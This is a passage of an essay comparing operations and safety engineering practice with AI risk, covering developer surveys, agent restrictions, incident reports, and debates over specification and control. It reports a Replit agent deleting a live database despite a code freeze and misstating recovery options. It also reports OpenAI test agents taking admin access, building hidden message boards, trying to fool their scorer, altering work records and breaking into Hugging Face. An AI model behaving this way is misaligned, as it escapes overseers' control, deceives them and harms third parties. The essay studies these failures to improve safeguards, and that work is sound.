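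A small poll by the research firm Gartner shows the effect of wording within a single group. In Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears*, 67% of 114 chief information officers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when asked how concerned they personally were about AI as an existential threat, 72% chose "slight" or "moderate" and 19% had no concern, leaving about 9% with a stronger concern. A journalist could truthfully report either that two thirds of these executives want action on extinction risk or that few are very worried about it.

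Results vary with the question format. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them over the next five years. Of the experts, 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone chose at random. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to get more priority. In the same survey series, according to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%.

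O'Donovan and colleagues object that such probability questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind that survey focuses on existential risk. These complaints are reasonable, but their own question cannot distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible from one who puts it at 20% and worries more about disinformation.

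The results of all these surveys also depend on who replies. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation, as she does most requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that people with less email or a stronger wish to be heard were more likely to answer. Engineers who are on call seem at least as likely as Mitchell to ignore an invitation.

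Newer polls of developers mostly ask about other things, such as trust. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a survey of over 49,000 developers by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* describes a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, with a warning that people who already use and care about AI were more likely to respond. One of its questions covered general risks. In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, the survey's organiser, Greif (2026), reports that job loss ranked first and that military use and environmental damage also ranked high. Greif attributes part of the concern about military use to news about the Pentagon at the time.

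That ranking is closer to the London result than to the 49%, as expected from a question about which risks matter most. No one appears to have asked IT staff the Spiceworks Ziff Davis question again since ChatGPT came out, so it is unknown how their answers have changed.

### How teams limit their AI agents

How engineers set up AI agents may reveal more about their practical knowledge than their opinions on extinction do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in live use or in a pilot.

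Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, 47% took fewer than five, and 74% relied on people to check their results. All the questions were optional, so the first two figures come from 60 answers and the third from only 31. Even if the sample was otherwise sound, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points for the 68% and 15 for the 74%. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% includes any use of human checks. A language model served as a judge for 52%, often alongside people.

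Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had engineers lay out the sequence of tasks in advance. An agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers, for example, always checks the patient's coverage first, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then for risks. One team's agent investigates incidents but can only read from the live system, so it writes a bug report for an engineer. Another recommends a repair for an engineer to carry out. Some teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy first, or give the agent the same permissions as the person using it. Several released their agents to their own employees before outsiders, because mistakes there do less harm and experts are close by. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

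An operations engineer would recognise these practices as least privilege and staged rollout, whether or not the teams use those names. Interviewees also described a familiar problem with upgrades, where a newer model can break an agent whose instructions and tests fit the old one. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one.

The teams had practical reasons for limiting the number of steps. Hard problems led to errors, the agents' plans were unpredictable, and long runs took too much time. When asked about their main challenge, 38% chose technical performance, a category that combines reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. An engineer would have the same reasons to stop an agent after ten steps even if they found the idea of rogue AI absurd. The limits show that practitioners don't trust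 current agents to work alone for long, but not what practitioners believe about catastrophe.

Agents have spread quickly since then. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a late April 2026 poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the previous year's survey. In the same poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and about 60% blocked agents from making changes to a system without approval. The growth figure compares a short poll with a much larger annual survey, and the two may have reached somewhat different groups, since the share of people who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. The published breakdowns by job title cover developers, architects, managers, executives, students and academics, but not operations engineers.

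Human approval seems to have remained the norm at least into the spring of 2026. It is less clear whether the ten-step limit still holds, because Stack Overflow did not ask about steps, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed in such a fast-moving field.

Companies that carefully limit what an agent can do don't necessarily test it well. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. Nineteen left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging the results. These gaps would worry an operations engineer, because a staged rollout helps only if someone can tell whether the new version is worse.

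### How far to trust what teams report

The people who run a system are the best source on why they built it as they did. If a team kept an old model because the new one broke its workflow, nobody could learn that from the log files. They are a weaker source on how well the system works, since they can report only the failures they noticed. They may also describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do, a gap known as "work as imagined" versus "work as done". For example, a team can truthfully say that a person approves every change, even if that person sometimes clicks "approve" without reading.

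How respondents were chosen is another problem. Pan and colleagues recruited through events and a course linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through their professional networks. A company whose agent had just deleted a customer's files might well decline an interview, and some companies forbid interviews altogether. Our World in Data likewise cautions that Stack Overflow's annual survey is not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Incident reports and controlled experiments are better ways to find out how often agents fail and whether the limits hold. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up.

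### Interviews about safety engineering methods

Interviews can also help explain why useful methods don't spread. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked whether people in the machine-learning industry could use safety engineers' methods for analysing part failures (FMEA) and unsafe control actions (STPA). Rismani was later a core writer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

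The team interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination, and the interviews did not focus on catastrophe. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. None was an expert in safety engineering. Rismani explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten minutes.

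The participants thought the methods could bring useful structure to their work, which many of them did with improvised checklists and brainstorming. This was a first impression after a very short introduction to the methods. Nobody carried out a full analysis, so the study can't show that either method would find problems that the existing reviews miss.

The participants knew much more about the obstacles, because they faced them every week. Companies reward product teams for launching and research teams for publishing, so a long review looks like a delay to both. One ethics analyst told Rismani and colleagues that product teams resist changes "because they just want to launch the product". In some companies the review was optional. In others, nobody knew who was responsible for a dataset shared by several teams, or the people who found a problem had no power to fix it. Martelaro and colleagues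 had found similar resistance in an earlier study based on eight interviews. They also concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

Differences in language also caused trouble. A product manager observed that sociologists start from harm, while engineers often think in terms of failure. The two groups can misunderstand each other when discussing a system that is reliable but unsafe.

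These accounts suggest that a company may fail to adopt a method even when the people responsible for risk like it. But the accounts come mostly from reviewers, who have their own reasons to see product teams as the obstacle. Rismani and colleagues had only two engineers in their sample, so they heard little from the people who would have to change the system and answer for a late launch.

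## What incident reports from running systems show

Practitioners write down what they know mainly in incident reports, the most detailed of which are post-mortems. These reports describe software that had too much authority and alarms that nobody acted on, and people worry about the same problems with advanced AI. But companies mostly choose which failures to publish and how much to say about them.

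### Automation in 189 software incidents

The VOID (Verica Open Incident Database) is a large public collection of such reports. It opened in 2021, and USENIX, the association behind SREcon, welcomed it because engineers at small companies had few ways to learn from other people's outages. Staff at Google or Amazon can learn from the many failures at their own company. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, counted 1,856 reports from 610 organisations in March 2022. They range from full post-mortems to social media posts, so an entry may explain an outage in detail or only acknowledge that it happened.

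Courtney Nash, who runs the VOID, later used it to study what automation does during an incident. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024), she searched the more than 10,000 reports it held by then for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". The search produced 459 reports, and she kept 189 for analysis. She coded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it. She also coded for manual intervention and follow-up work.

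Automation often had several of these roles in one incident, and people had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents. The VOID (2024) lists some ways automation made things worse, such as cutting engineers off from the logs they needed. Another is the retry storm, in which programs that get no response keep resending their requests and overload the systems that still work. When Facebook was unreachable for over six hours in October 2021, phones and websites everywhere kept looking up its address. This was reasonable behavior for any one phone, but according to USENIX, traffic to the servers that handle such lookups rose as much as thirtyfold, and some could not handle the load.

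Nash's 75% figure supports the claim that when automation is involved in an outage serious enough to publish, people usually have to end it, as Bainbridge would have expected. It doesn't measure how often automation fails, because nobody writes a report when a load balancer moves traffic away from a dead server without trouble. The search terms also included "alert", and alerts are meant to summon a person, so some of the human intervention may be automation working as planned. The 189 reports are less than 2% of the collection, and a keyword search misses any engineer who wrote "the script" instead of "automation".

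### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Companies usually decide how much to reveal about an incident, but a regulator can demand a full account. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares until a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

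In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges. The software on these servers divided each customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program but didn't retest Power Peg, since nobody was using it.

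In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote a new feature for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. They reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, whose old code they intended to delete at the same time. From 27 July they installed the new version on a few servers a day, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

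Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order.

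Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account as soon as the market opened. The account's $2 million limit was not connected to the software sending the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

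Knight needed about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it held about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. These positions eventually cost Knight $460 million, about 7% of their combined size. Describing this as a loss of $10 million a minute is misleading, because the 45 minutes is how long the positions took to build up.

Several ordinary safeguards were missing. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or monitoring that included the e-mails could have prevented the event. An automatic stop at a preset limit would have reduced the damage whatever the cause.

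Knight used two practices that operations engineers recommend, a staged rollout and a rollback, but neither helped. The staged rollout did not reveal the fault because the new orders did not arrive until 1 August. Google's region-by-region release in 2025 similarly missed a fault that was still dormant. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle the inputs it will now receive. When Knight removed the new code, incoming orders still carried the reused switch, which made things worse.

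Some of the missing knowledge already existed at Knight. Other groups there had written procedures for installing software, and one trading group had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices on a live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Teams at one firm didn't share these lessons with each other, which makes it less surprising that lessons from operations engineers rarely reach AI researchers.

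The penalty was $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order is unusually thorough, but the SEC wrote it knowing which 97 e-mails mattered. It omits how many other automated messages Knight's staff received that month and rightly ignored.

### The Replit database

Knight's software contained no AI and followed its code exactly. AI agents have since caused similar trouble on a much smaller scale. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes, but the agent deleted his live database (NDTV, *Replit AI deleted a code base during a 12-day coding experiment*). It then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a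 catastrophic failure*, 2025).

The headline of SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes the agent as if it were a guilty employee. An engineer writing a post-mortem would ask why an agent used for development could write to the live database. Development was not separated from production, a measure that applies least privilege to whole environments. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat and left the agent's permissions unchanged.

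Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, seems to have agreed. He said the deletion "should never be possible", and his team began separating the databases over the weekend. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, he also promised staging environments, where people can test changes before they go live, and pointed out that Replit had backups.

The public account rests largely on Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, although Masad also promised a post-mortem. Accounts of the recovery differ. Fortune says Lemkin retrieved the data manually, while the software engineer Jack Vanlightly says Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and the rollback worked.

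In *Remediation* (July 2025), Vanlightly compares the case with one involving Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. A user asked it to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked it to undo the damage, the agent looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

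Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the problem, because the same mistaken beliefs may spoil the repair. He would check whether each potentially damaging action can be undone, and he borrows several safeguards from databases. Engineers can log each operation before it happens, keep old versions of data, and store backups that the agent cannot alter. He acknowledges that some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an e-mail that the wrong person has already read. His advice is convincing for files and databases, but it helps much less with harm that is irreversible from the start.

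### An outage at OpenAI

A better-documented case occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the company's technical report on it is essentially a long post-mortem. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access and got the software packages they needed from an internal service.

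On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to that service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents kept using the service heavily for another week, until it failed late on 4 July.

On 5 July the responders found an unauthorised user account with lasting access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

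OpenAI had not applied least privilege. It had given many research workloads the same credential for the service, and it removed that credential from new workloads only after the outage. Its incident response also had no rule that forced a pause while responders were unsure what they were seeing. OpenAI writes that incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance at the time, although responders had found it on 27 June and another internal team had noticed similar activity in late May. As at Knight, the people who fixed the fault dealt with the specific weakness and left the wider problem in place.

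### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July agents in new ExploitGym runs set up another message board and got access to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. After an alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems, OpenAI investigated and discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably the intruders. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's lack of awareness among the main takeaways.

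OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

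Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They quickly found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them, although OpenAI had not implemented that check. They therefore started looking for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of this effort.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators' account is probably better because they examined the reasons agents gave for joining, though a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour.

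The agents were strikingly organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Agents adopted shared signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

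Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found places in about 7% of the transcripts where the record misstated what an agent had run, all of which appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These two statements may concern different records, since Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team saw no agent succeed in altering the original transcripts afterwards.

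The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI models, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers objected that one of those models had played a minor part in the attack. One reader wanted the kind of access and independence that American transport accident investigators have.

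For an operations engineer, the most important restriction is that the outside review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The reviewers checked what the agents did, but the explanation of why the on-call staff let the June run continue comes only from OpenAI.

### What an operations engineer would have foreseen

Much of the failure at OpenAI would be familiar to anyone who has been on call for a running system. Engineers had put the agents in separate compartments but connected them all to one shared service, so the separation depended on that service. An alert went off two weeks before the break-in, but the people who received it had an understandable reason to do nothing, because they would expect odd network activity from a hacking test.

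OpenAI's new rules for its monitors reverse the choice made in June. The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a tool to halt whole classes of tests quickly, much like the "Big Red Button" that Google's engineers recommend. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if so, somebody also received an alert on 27 June, so the rule about pausing seems at least as important as paging the team sooner.

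The broken tasks were also an ordinary problem. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Engineers routinely remove tests that can never pass, usually because such tests waste time and teach people to ignore failures. Few would have predicted that leaving them in would contribute to an attack on another company.

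The agents' coordination is much further from ordinary experience. In a retry storm, thousands of programs also act at once, but they all do the same thing and none learns from the others. These agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and kept looking for new routes when one was closed. Operations engineers mostly deal with faults that stay where they are until somebody finds them. Security engineers face opponents who search for weaknesses, and OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour to a coordinated attack by people. But those opponents are normally outsiders, while these agents were the company's own test subjects.

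People who study AI risk were surprised too. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild". A LessWrong moderator wrote that people had long predicted the general pattern, in which capable agents pursue an unremarkable goal with no regard for what anyone wanted, but had not predicted details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their chances. An operations engineer could have anticipated the ignored alert and the shared credential. Both claims of foresight are much easier to make afterwards. Predictions written down beforehand would be better evidence, but few people had made any specific enough to check.

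### How practitioners read these events

David Woods of Ohio State University had at least given a warning seven months earlier. Woods studies how people and automation work together in aviation, medicine and software, so he is closer to a safety researcher than to an operations engineer. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) argued that giving more authority to more capable machines makes their misbehaviour more consequential, and called such systems "strong and wrong". He described the current course as racing towards "safety and systems engineering malpractice".

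Woods's evidence included a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. They found that automated systems could counteract a crew's recovery attempts and could hide the misbehaviour of other automated systems. Connections between systems could also turn what looked like independent backups into a single point of failure. Woods extends these findings from aircraft to AI agents by argument. He was right that agents would misbehave, but the second half of his title fits the events of July 2026 less well, because the agents coordinated very effectively with one another while the people in charge were left out.

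J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial company Chime, has collected smaller cases. He discussed Bainbridge's ironies at SREcon in March 2026 in *The Ironies of AI²* (Reed, 2026). In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a version of the talk for another conference, he described a person who asked an AI agent to change some text but to check with them first. The agent gave the job to a second agent and then approved the result on the person's behalf.

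In another of Reed's stories, engineers in the middle of an incident asked an AI model to translate a piece of code into Go, a programming language they barely knew. The result had no tests, the team struggled to review it, and it caused a second incident. Reed thinks this made the original incident two to three times as long, but admits he can't prove it. He asks only that engineers tell the person coordinating the response when they are using AI. If the coordinator had known, he says, they would probably have found somebody who knew Go.

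Engineers shared these stories in an online community devoted to learning from incidents, so they are second-hand and nobody knows how typical they are. But they show a kind of knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Reed opposes leaving incident reviews to AI summaries because a summary covers only what people wrote down. He recalls an incident that happened because somebody came *back* from holiday, and nothing in the logs would have pointed a model to that cause.

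Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer, responded directly to the break-in with *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Surfing Complexity, August 2026). He disagreed with Boris Tane's proposal to put AI agents on call and let them page a human when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he fears complicated outages in which the agents do not detect that they are stuck, keep attempting repairs and make matters worse. Engineers would then inherit a problem that was already too hard for the agents, plus whatever the agents had done to it, and might have to fight them for control.

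Hochstein infers from the OpenAI case that agents may pursue a goal in ways no colleague would, and he does not expect more capable models to become easier to predict. This is a forecast, and he cites no outage that followed the whole sequence, but each part has a precedent. Knight's engineers spread the fault while trying to remove it, and Nash found cases of automation hindering repairs. A reader of the post drew the comparison with Knight and added that fast agents might also save some systems that people would lose.

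These readings largely agree, but they are not independent. Woods cites Hochstein, Reed relies on Woods, and all three draw on the same tradition of research into how people cope with automation. The readings are also mostly about outages. After watching OpenAI's presentation about its agents breaking into another company, Hochstein worried about how hard the next big outage would be to fix.

### What never reaches a report

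Incident reports describe failures but seldom include how many times the same failure could have happened. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they occurred. One deleted database in a thousand sessions with Replit's agent would be alarming, while one in a hundred million would be a remarkable safety record. It is unclear from the public accounts of Lemkin's case which rate is closer to the truth. Some reliability engineers therefore want AI developers to publish hours or tasks of use along with failures.

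The OpenAI case has at least a rough denominator. Wijk and colleagues say the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were about 1% to 6% of them. That range comes from a hacking test with many impossible tasks and without the usual safeguards. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software used in its products could cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be far lower, but ordinary use also involves vastly more agents.

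Companies choose whether to publish incident reports, which distorts the record in ways that are hard to correct. A company may publish a thorough post-mortem because it has a healthy engineering culture, or because its customers noticed the outage and demanded an explanation. A company that publishes nothing may have few failures or may keep them private. The number of reports a company publishes is therefore poor evidence of how reliable its systems are. Nash (2022) also warns against comparing incidents by how long they lasted, since two hour-long outages can differ completely in how confusing and dangerous they were.

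Reports of near misses are scarcer still, though Nash considers them especially useful because engineers can study them without the pressure and blame that follow a real outage. In one of her examples, from the software company GitLab in 2019, an engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The team found that a security certificate had expired and that they had lost the key behind it. The live site was still running only because its existing connections had not been interrupted, and every repair the team considered involved restarting all the services at once. No outage followed, and the story is public because GitLab chose to write it up.

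AI laboratories probably have many such stories. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log every such incident systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Such a log might have included the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026. An internal team saw some of that activity at the time, but OpenAI described it publicly only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

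## Arguments over whether engineering experience carries over to advanced AI

An operations engineer could have anticipated much of what went wrong at Knight Capital, Replit and OpenAI, but that does not show that the same experience would help with far more capable AI systems. Nobody can test this directly yet, so people argue from comparisons with spacecraft, refineries and computer security, and their conclusions depend heavily on which comparison they choose.

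### Achiam's charge and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained on Twitter in 2021 that people who worry about existential risk had rejected other fields' safety practices wholesale. He counted himself among them, but called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such smart people had ever made. In 2022 he suggested that developers instead write hundreds of pages specifying, for each use of an AI system, how it must behave and how much error is tolerable.

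Achiam wrote that partly in reply to Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned alignment researcher. Byrnes eventually answered him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), defending what Achiam saw as a mistake. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. His own work was mostly early design studies, and he doesn't claim to be an expert on high-reliability engineering.

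His colleagues started with an exact specification. A sensor might have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, with no more than a certain amount of noise. They knew the environment it had to work in, including the temperatures, vibrations and radiation. They understood the device well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. When they tested it, they compared many measurements with those predictions, because a mismatch could reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

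Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lack all three. He imagines an AGI that, like Jeff Bezos, spends years building an innovative company. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do without a specification. It would also operate in a world that it and other AGIs were changing, and nobody understands such a system well enough to predict what it would do there.

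However, Byrnes calls the engineers' practices the "bare minimum" for a task that has to succeed on the first try. He thinks such a task would be hopeless without them and very difficult even with them. The solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it reached the Sun's atmosphere, and he thinks people would also get only one chance with AGIs that could seize power permanently. He says he doesn't know how to apply the practices to AGI, but he suspects that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives. He also doubts that any AI company has the time or the culture for this kind of work.

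Achiam and Byrnes both want more rigour and disagree mainly about whether a long document would provide it. But Byrnes's comparison with a space probe is very demanding. Operations engineers rarely have an exact specification or a full model of the service they run, and Cook thought large systems always contain flaws. These engineers use rollbacks and staged releases because they can't predict everything. The lack of a specification is therefore a much weaker objection to using their methods than to building AI like a space probe. They do need the chance to try again, however, and Byrnes expects that to be missing.

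### Objections from engineers

Several people who build systems for a living did join this debate, in the comments on Byrnes's essay. One had worked on human spaceflight, another on large systems at cloud providers, and a third on high-reliability distributed systems, which spread work across many machines.

The distributed systems engineer agreed that nobody can do high-reliability engineering on AI yet, but suggested thinking about a data centre of AIs instead of one artificial Bezos. If 99.9% of them were aligned, the task would be to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, which engineers know something about. This engineer knew how to turn 99% reliability into 99.99% or even 99.999%, but had never worked beyond that. The cloud engineer added that each improvement after about 99.9% takes far more money than the last and sacrifices far more features and speed, and expected competitors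 to overtake any company that pursued it.

Other commenters wanted to specify only what an AI must not do. One said that if lightning must never strike a piece of equipment, then being outdoors in a thunderstorm is an unsafe state, whatever the equipment is doing. STPA uses similar reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that the law is already a fairly detailed list of prohibitions.

Byrnes had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a clever AI would find loopholes in a list if it obeyed only the letter, and that "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages if it obeyed the spirit. He is probably right about loopholes but too dismissive of the 300 pages. Well-meaning people often disagree about what is bad, which is why hospitals have written rules on who may read a patient's records. A commenter who was otherwise sympathetic to Byrnes noted that labs already write long and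 growing specifications for how their chatbots should handle medical advice or requests for help making a bioweapon.

Instead of trying to specify the AI's behaviour, one commenter would focus on something simpler, such as a switch that cuts power to the data centre and has no network connection. Engineers could make that switch extremely reliable, but somebody would still have to decide to use it. OpenAI's responders could have stopped the test run in June 2026, but the on-call staff advised that this wasn't necessary. The switch also wouldn't help if copies of the AI were already running elsewhere.

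Another reader thought engineers should aim for narrow targets, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that is safe on a dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car may be as reliable as its makers say and still crash at high speed in the rain. This is the problem of distribution shift, which arises because reliability is defined only for stated conditions. Reaching 99.99% would be a real achievement, but the figure would apply only to attacks like those in the tests.

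### One failure in two vocabularies

A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines argued in a 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that safety engineering overlaps with work on advanced AI. The engineer has designed safety cases and attended failure investigations, and also takes existential risk from AI seriously. AI researchers call it "specification gaming" when a system follows its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. The engineer considers this the same failure that safety engineers have long blamed on incomplete requirements.

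Suppose a team tells a delivery drone to take the shortest route but forgets to tell it to avoid the airport, and it flies across the runway. A safety engineer would call this a missing requirement, and an AI researcher would call it a negative side effect, like a cleaning robot breaking a vase. Both machines followed instructions that left out something their owners cared about.

The engineer therefore designs as though a machine will carry out every instruction in the narrowest and most inconvenient way. But the post rejects better rules as a solution, because nobody can list everything that might happen. It recommends limiting where a machine operates, adding layers of control, and having people other than the designers challenge the design. On this point the safety engineer's view is closer to Byrnes's than to Achiam's.

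The comparison works well for how these failures arise. Some experimental evidence suggests that AI errors may resemble industrial accidents, which would strengthen the comparison. It works less well for what happens after someone finds the failure. Adding the airport to the drone's map closes that gap. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers often train it not to, and that training can have a worse result.

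*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for MIRI, a research institute that focuses on extinction risk, explains the danger in terms from the oil industry. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, while a flat spare is a hidden failure because the driver may not discover it until they need it. Developers who reward a model for passing tests of deception may get an honest model, or they may get one that is better at hiding its deception, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Safety engineers have plenty of experience with hidden failures, but their repairs do not usually create them.

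### Whether AI is software

David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024) gives another reason why engineers' instincts might mislead them. It describes ordinary software as instructions that people wrote, which determine how it fails. Programmers can test each part against what they expected and correct the source code. Developers of an AI model choose its structure and training data, but an algorithm then sets a huge number of parameters. If the model gives a bad answer, nobody can simply find the faulty line and fix it.

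One reader replied that AI is software in roughly the way a person is chemistry, which is true but seldom helps explain what they do. Manheim adopted the comparison in *Technologies and Terminology*, a follow-up in which he conceded that he had misstated his case. He had also compared AI with tidier software than most engineers work with. Another reader pointed out that in ordinary software, tests are often wrong or missing, bugs arise from unexpected combinations of code and data, and some failures come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

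The most substantial objection came from a commenter who described how systems engineers handle components they can't fully trust. A Tesla Cybertruck has two steering motors, with separate controllers and power supplies, so one fault should not leave the driver without steering. Similarly, engineers can put an AI model inside ordinary software that checks its outputs and takes over when the risk seems high. The commenter could not see how such a model would cause a catastrophe if competent engineers prevented it from changing itself or exchanging messages with other AIs.

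Manheim answered that this constrains an AI without controlling it. For an operations engineer that may be enough, since least privilege and isolation are meant to work even if nobody understands the program inside. His argument is a good reason not to expect a quick fix in the code, but it does little to weaken the case for these outer defences. The commenter's case is weaker where it assumes that engineers will build them properly. OpenAI's agents, for example, found a way to exchange messages even though OpenAI did not intend to let them.

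### A first attempt that must succeed

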